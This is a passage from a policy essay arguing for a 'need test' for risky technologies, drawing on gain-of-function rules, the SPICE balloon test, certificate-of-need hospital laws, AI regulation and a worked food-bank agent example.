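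In 2019, *Science* reported that the reviewers had approved continued funding for the two groups that had made the ferret viruses. The government had not announced the decisions or published the reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge how seriously the reviewers had considered other methods. Only a few projects ever reached the review group, and the need test had little effect on the rest. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework didn't define clearly enough which projects funders had to refer for review.

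The rules have since changed twice. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) The White House missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and approved a replacement on 20 July 2026.

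The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It replaces both the 2024 policy and the earlier framework, according to the law firm Butler Snow's summary, *new federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*. Officials will now look mainly at an experiment's possible consequences, and less at whether the organism is on a list.

ASPR, the part of the health department that prepares for emergencies, describes the banned work in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as research that poses the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". That wording suggests a net-benefit test, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes an outright ban on any research that fits the definition. Neither agency mentions comparing an experiment with safer methods.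 The United States therefore seems to have moved from asking whether a dangerous experiment is needed to deciding in advance not to fund certain kinds.

At the end of July, work that NIH had flagged as possibly dangerous was still on hold. Officials had 90 days to establish an independent review body and 120 days to publish detailed guidance, so both deadlines fell before the end of November. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The warning may be right, but nobody has good figures for how many outbreaks such research has helped stop or how many accidents the pauses have prevented.

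### A balloon experiment in Norfolk

The SPICE project studied whether people could cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2011, its British researchers planned a test in which they would fly a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. The water was harmless, and there would have been only enough to fill a bath or two.

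The research council that was paying for SPICE attached a condition to the test. The team had to pass a stage gate, a review that companies use to decide whether a product may move to its next phase. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe it in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). An independent panel asked whether the team had:

- identified the risks of the test and made them acceptable
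- complied with the relevant regulations
- explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly
- described possible future uses and effects, and arranged to review them
- found ways to understand what the public and other interested people thought

In June 2011, the panel was satisfied on the first two points but wanted more work on the others. A review of only the balloon's safety would have let the team go ahead. In September, the council postponed the test while the researchers did that work, and environmental groups campaigned to stop the project completely.

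The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Its leader, Matthew Watson, said the main reasons were that there were no agreed rules for this kind of experiment and that people involved in the project had applied for a patent on similar technology, which created a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory and computer research continued.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten define responsible innovation as taking care of the future by collectively looking after science and innovation in the present. In their four-part framework, researchers anticipate possible effects, reflect on their own assumptions, include other people in the discussion and change course in response. Stilgoe and his colleagues also suggest asking why researchers want to do the work, who will benefit and what the alternatives are.

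Those last questions come close to a need test, but the SPICE panel could decide without answering them. A team could have met all five conditions without showing that anyone needed to spray particles into the sky, or that cutting emissions would not serve the same purpose. The panel did get the researchers to discuss the purpose of their work before the experiment, which reviewers of scientific projects seldom manage. The evidence for the method is still thin, because it comes from one small test and the three researchers who describe it were involved in the review.

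### When hospitals have to prove need

US states have tested a different meaning of need on a much larger scale. In about 35 of them, a hospital or clinic must obtain a certificate of need before making certain investments, such as adding beds, opening a surgery centre or buying an expensive scanner. New York passed the first such law in 1964. Congress pushed the other states to follow in 1974, then repealed the federal requirement in the 1980s.

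The laws were supposed to save money. In the 1960s, many insurers paid hospitals whatever their care had cost, and the researcher Milton Roemer had observed that hospitals tended to fill any bed they built. Legislators hoped that having fewer unneeded beds would reduce unnecessary stays.

An applicant has to show the state that local people need more of the service. Officials typically compare the population with the number of beds or machines already in the area. This tests for a local shortage. It differs from the need test for CFCs because officials don't ask whether something less risky could serve patients as well. But it shows what can happen when newcomers have to prove they are needed and established organisations don't.

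Conover and Bailey reviewed 90 studies for *Certificate of need laws* (2020). They found no definitive answer on how the laws affect spending, access or patients' health. Their own calculation from existing research suggested that the laws' costs exceed their benefits, but they cautioned that confident conclusions would require more and better studies.

Studies of heart surgery show how hard it is to tell whether certificate-of-need rules help patients. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) examined more than 900,000 older patients who had bypass operations between 1994 and 1999. The odds of death were 22 per cent higher in states without such rules for heart surgery, even after the researchers allowed for differences between patients. One plausible reason is that the rules concentrated operations in fewer hospitals, whose surgeons got more practice. But Ho, Ku-Goto and Jollis (2009) followed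 states over time and found that death rates fell in those that dropped the rules, compared with those that kept them, although the difference didn't last. Their method is more convincing because states with and without the rules may differ in many other ways.

The strongest objection is that the process can limit competition. In many states, existing hospitals can formally oppose a rival's application, and they have a financial reason to say the area already has enough beds. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which enforce US competition law, have argued for years that hospitals use the process to keep competitors out.

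Control of the reviewing board can also be worth a lot of money. In 2006, a federal jury convicted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, of bribing Alabama's governor for a seat on the board that decided these applications. Norwegian officials responded to a milder version of this danger in 1965. According to Hobæk and Lie, they ruled out personal meetings between drug companies and the people who decided whether a drug was needed, and told the companies to put their questions in writing.

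## What a test of need would ask of AI developers

No authority reviews AI capabilities the way Norway once reviewed medicines, but researchers have drawn up questions that developers could put to themselves.

### Tools for deciding whether to build

An early set of questions comes from Baumer and Silberman's *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), a short paper for designers of computer systems. It suggests that designers ask:

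- whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work equally well
- whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses
- whether it solves a version of the problem that suits a computer, and not the problem people actually have

One of the paper's examples is a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden to find the warm spots for tomatoes. Gardeners have found these spots without sensors for centuries, and a beginner could ask a neighbour. The third question is especially useful for AI developers because they prefer to train models on tasks that a computer can grade. A carbon calculator may show a driver that a hybrid produces lower emissions than an ordinary car, but it does little to make the driver consider a bicycle.

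Baumer and Silberman illustrated their questions with other people's projects. They didn't test whether designers who asked the questions built anything differently.

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) involved the intended users of *The Situate AI Guidebook* from the start. Over eight months, they worked with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community groups to write 132 questions for agencies considering an AI tool. They wanted to prevent failures like Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which the state used for more than two years before discovering that over 90 per cent of the cases it flagged were false.

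The guidebook's questions for staff include what evidence shows that the problem exists, what evidence suggests that technology could help, and what problems the tool might create elsewhere if it worked perfectly. After a workshop, a facilitator writes a report with the group's recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it, and the agency publishes the report for comment. The group doesn't have to agree, because participants thought requiring consensus would be impractical.

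The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. On the guidebook's web page, Kawakami and colleagues still call version 1 a work in progress and report no results.

Hollanek and colleagues, whose toolkit requires a team to justify using AI before going any further, also tell teams that the people a system would affect have a right to reject it. The researchers refined the toolkit with product managers and engineers but left the results of user testing to later papers. They acknowledge that people in industry rarely use such toolkits. Academics often write them without industry's help, and many practitioners don't know they exist.

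*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what these questions can reveal. It describes a review by outside assessors, who begin by asking whether AI would be better than the way people do the job now. The researchers tried the review on two real systems, one of which tagged business documents at a large private company. They learned from interviews with four employees that the company had pushed the project partly to show it was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users. One designer said this led to "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never put the tool into use.

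A need test at the start could have saved the company that money. But the company had already dropped the tool when the researchers arrived, so their trial shows only that the test's questions can explain a failure afterwards.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in checking AI systems. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review, and another thought the method less suitable for general-purpose AI. None of the four research groups reports trying its questions on a frontier model.

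### What people think they would lose

To apply a need test fairly, a company also has to estimate what people would lose if it didn't build something. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 people in the United States about this. Participants thought of uses for a system like today's chatbots and for a more capable one five to ten years away. Each then picked the use they expected AI to change most, described the harms and benefits of developing it and of not developing it, and said whether it should be developed.

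In all, 83 per cent said the application should be developed. When they considered the harm of not developing it, about a third mentioned limits on human potential, such as wasted time, about a quarter mentioned losing help or information, and 17 per cent saw no harm. But 43 per cent thought that doing without the application would help people grow, for example by learning skills or depending less on technology, and 18 per cent thought it would protect jobs.

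The harm participants expected from *not* developing an application best predicted whether they said yes or no. On a common scale, its effect was 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the benefits of developing the application. The harms of developing it had no statistically clear effect on their answer. A company that lists only a capability's benefits therefore leaves out the harm of not developing it, which seems to matter most to the public.

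Some participants applied something close to a need test without being asked to. Two of them considered AI help with buying groceries. One supported it, while the other opposed it because people who do their own shopping go out and meet others. Opponents more often pointed out that other solutions had advantages technology couldn't offer.

People chose the uses themselves and probably thought of good ones, so the 83 per cent doesn't measure support for what AI companies are building. Only 11 per cent of the chosen uses concerned work, which is the main subject of benchmarks like GDPval. More than half of those who rejected their own example also thought such AI shouldn't exist, so their answers partly reflect a general attitude.

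Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, avoided the first problem by writing the descriptions themselves. They asked 197 people about ten uses, including an AI lawyer, an AI primary school teacher and an app that suggests healthier food. Participants were less willing to accept AI in professional roles than in personal ones, and disagreed more about the professional roles. They were also more likely to rely on a rule, such as that some work needs a human being, when they rejected a use than when they accepted it.

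A need test should let people object to the means as well as the outcome. Parents might object to a machine teaching young children, for example, and better exam results wouldn't resolve that objection. A reviewer who compared only exam results would miss it and might conclude that an AI teacher was as good as a human one.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU AI Act nor the two main US state laws on frontier AI require a developer to prove that anyone needs a new capability.

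The EU's AI Act bans some purposes. Companies may not sell or use a system that manipulates or deceives people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and that are likely to cause significant harm. They also may not use one to exploit people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm, or to read the emotions of workers and pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators decided in advance that no benefit could justify these practices, as with radioactive toys.

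The bans apply once a company sells a system or puts it into use, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. A company could therefore train a highly manipulative model without breaking the ban, unless it sold or used the model in a system that manipulates people in the prohibited way.

The EU AI Act contains a test of need, but it applies to the police rather than to AI developers. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only when strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. They must consider how much harm would follow if they didn't use it, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. European lawmakers therefore think an authority can judge need, at least when it considers one dangerous use at a time.

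For many other high-risk systems, public bodies and companies that provide public services must assess the effects on people's rights, but they don't have to compare the system with another way of doing the job. Hollanek and colleagues point out that the duty to assess these effects doesn't apply to big technology companies.

Some scholars expect more of governments. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how people deliberate about AI, cites the view that public institutions must prove that their AI systems are beneficial and justifiable. This case is strong because people can stop using a chatbot they dislike, but a family can't switch child welfare agencies to avoid an AI system.

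California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. A company can comply by listing "software development" as a use, without explaining why anyone needs a model that is better at it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a safety test that the final law leaves out. It would have banned developers from releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

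### An agent with six weeks and $20,000

Suppose a company wants to build an agent that can work unsupervised for six weeks and spend up to $20,000 of its customer's money. The company's best example of a customer is a food bank. Shops and wholesalers offer the food bank surplus stock at low prices, often at night, and the volunteers miss many of the offers.

The purpose is to get more surplus food to hungry people, which is important and specific enough to test. As in the voice example, the company could not name the capability itself, "letting an agent buy things for weeks without supervision", as the purpose.

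Reviewers would then find out how the food bank misses offers. Suppose it receives 100 useful offers a month. Of these, 70 stay open for at least a day, 20 close within a few hours and 10 close within minutes. Eight of those last 10 are for ordinary foods from regular suppliers. The offers arrive as messages in many formats, so a simple program can't read them reliably, but the company could build several tools that do less than the full agent.

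| Version | What it does without approval | Offers it could catch, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tool | Sorts the messages and lists the best offers each morning | 70 |
| Daily agent with approval | Prepares orders, which volunteers approve by phone | 90 |
| Daily agent with an allowance | Also buys listed foods from known suppliers, up to $200 an order | 98 |
| Proposed agent | Buys anything from anyone for six weeks, up to $20,000 in total | 100 |

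The proposed agent catches two more offers than the version with an allowance. It also saves the volunteers three hours a month, assuming they would otherwise spend two minutes approving each of 90 orders. But the food bank could lose $20,000 to one clever fraud.

An agent that runs for weeks may also learn suppliers' habits, such as which shop marks down its bread on Thursdays. But an agent that starts a new run each day can save this in a file for the next one. Even if one continuous run is better, the company could let the agent watch the market for six weeks without letting it spend money for that long.

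On these figures, the proposed agent fails the need test and the version with an allowance may pass. But if 40 of the 100 offers closed within minutes and came from unfamiliar suppliers, the allowance would be of little use and the food bank would have a much better case for the full agent. The company would still have to show that the agent was safe enough.

A trial could measure how much the extra autonomy adds. The company could randomly assign 40 food banks to use the proposed agent for eight weeks and another 40 to use the version with an allowance. It would compare how much food each group distributed, how much money it wasted and how many hours its volunteers worked. Before starting, the company should agree with the food banks on how large a difference would justify the extra autonomy.

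The researchers should also measure how much food reaches people across the whole area. If one charity's agent accepts every offer within seconds, a charity without an agent may get less. The agent would then look successful although it had only moved food from one group of hungry people to another.

The trial would be much worse at measuring rare disasters. Forty agents running for eight weeks would give the company 320 agent-weeks of experience. If an agent made a disastrous purchase on average once every 1,000 weeks, the chance of seeing none during the trial would be 0.999³²⁰, or about 73 per cent. Yet if the company sold the agent to 100,000 customers, it could expect about 100 such purchases a week.

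A practical advantage of the need test is that a company can often measure the benefit of extra autonomy much sooner than it can measure a rare danger. If the benefit is almost nothing, the company can reject the more dangerous version without working out how dangerous it is.

A frontier developer could run a similar comparison before it trains a model for six-week tasks. It would restart its current agent every morning with the agent's own notes and measure how much worse it did. OpenAI's Dots already ask for approval before sensitive actions, so a version with approval is possible. If the restarted agent did nearly as well, the developer would have little reason to pay for the longer training.

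### Nobody can foresee what a general model is for

A developer can't list everything a general model will be useful for. People who asked what the first laser was for didn't get a good answer, yet lasers became valuable, and a model's ability to plan or remember may turn out to be just as valuable. A strict need test could stop developers from building such abilities before anyone discovered their best uses.

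A test of need is best applied only to what a developer trains a model to do or permits it to do. A company that orders thousands of tasks in which a model spends money has chosen a goal, and the people who placed the order can explain why. A company deciding whether an agent may pay a stranger without asking can also explain its decision. Neither company has to predict what else the model might do.

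The need test is weak in some cases, and reviewers then have to rely on the safety test. If a model became skilled at spending money as a by-product of its training, reviewers would have no target to assess. Once people could download the model, reviewers would have no decision about permissions to assess either. Some targets, such as better reasoning, are also so broad that a company could justify them with almost any purpose.

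Researchers also need room to try things that have no obvious use. A company could let them run small experiments freely, but ask for proof of need before paying for a large training run or releasing the capability to customers.

### Nobody is entitled to define need

Baumer and Silberman quote a World Bank official who asked in 1996 what "needs" could mean for a family that already had two cars, three televisions and two video recorders. People buy many things they don't need, and in a free country they usually don't have to justify it. Norwegian drug officials never defined need, which gave them great power over the companies that applied to them.

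A company or regulator can avoid much of this by applying the test only to capabilities that put other people at serious risk. Nobody should have to prove that they need a chess program. But a company that builds a model with dangerous biological skills exposes people to a risk they never accepted, and those people can reasonably ask what the model is for. Developers already decide for everyone whether such capabilities are worth the risk, usually without publishing their reasons.

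Making sure the right people are consulted is harder. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county said that community engagement had been a priority throughout, but it mostly consulted staff and professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers and a family court judge, who stood in for the families.

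An AI company could easily make the same mistake by asking hospital managers what patients need. The community advocates who worked with Kawakami and colleagues wanted agencies to pay people for their time, offer several ways to take part and tell them afterwards what resulted. These measures would help, but they wouldn't settle who decides when patients and managers disagree.

Some people want to leave the decision about whether to build the most far-reaching capability to the public. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build such AI safely and controllably.

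The first condition is a safety test. The second is unusual because people could refuse superintelligence even if it were safe, for instance because they saw no need for it. The limits that AI companies proposed in 2026 depend mainly on safeguards and human control, but under the Statement, a developer with excellent safeguards would still have to persuade the public.

Public support isn't the same as need, though. A majority might want something for a trivial reason or reject something that a small group of patients badly needs. The Statement also doesn't explain how to measure support, or whether people in every country would have a say. Still, superintelligence would affect everyone, so public consent is more appropriate for it than for a tool that helps a few thousand patients and endangers nobody else.

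### Refusal has hidden costs

When a company decides not to build a useful product, the people it would have helped usually never find out, so they can't complain as the victims of a harmful product can. Reviewers may therefore become too cautious, since they are blamed for accidents but not for missed benefits. The participants in the study by Mun and colleagues cared a great deal about these missed benefits.

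A need test counts these losses, but it measures them against the best alternative. If the food bank doesn't get the proposed agent, it loses two offers a month and some of its volunteers' time. It would lose all 100 offers only if it had no other way to buy food. Companies often exaggerate the losses from refusal by comparing their product with nothing.

That answer depends on the alternative being available. If the company rejects the full agent and then decides that the version with an allowance isn't profitable enough to build, the food bank gets neither. American asthma patients got new inhalers when the old ones disappeared, but many had to pay much more for them. Anyone who rejects a capability because a safer alternative would meet the need should therefore say who will provide that alternative, when, and at what price.

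Reviewers should also reconsider the case if the alternative fails to appear. In the meantime, a company could make exceptions for customers with an unusual need, as Norway did with medicines.

The test takes time and money, which is another reason to save it for serious risks. An eight-week trial would be much harder for a start-up to afford than for OpenAI. If every small feature needed one, the biggest companies would probably gain the most.

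### Rivals abroad will build it anyway

If an American company refuses to build an agent with its own budget, a Chinese company may sell one instead. Like the other arguments from competition, this is a reason against refusing alone, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the agent.

A food bank has the same problem no matter which company sells the solution. But a rival's work can create a new need when it threatens people. If a hostile government builds AI that attacks power grids, for instance, the defenders may need AI of similar strength to protect the grids. This threat would not create a need for such AI in unrelated uses, such as shopping.

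Governments can also apply rules on permissions to foreign companies that sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers its system in the EU, wherever the company is based. If EU law required approval for large purchases by AI agents, a Chinese company selling agents there would have to comply too.

A market rule can't control what a foreign company trains for its own use. If a capability would endanger people everywhere, such as AI that builds its own successors without human control, one country's need test would achieve little unless other countries adopted it. Governments did adopt a shared test for chemicals that destroy ozone, and scientists detected violations by measuring the air. Governments have no comparable way to detect what a company is training its models to do.
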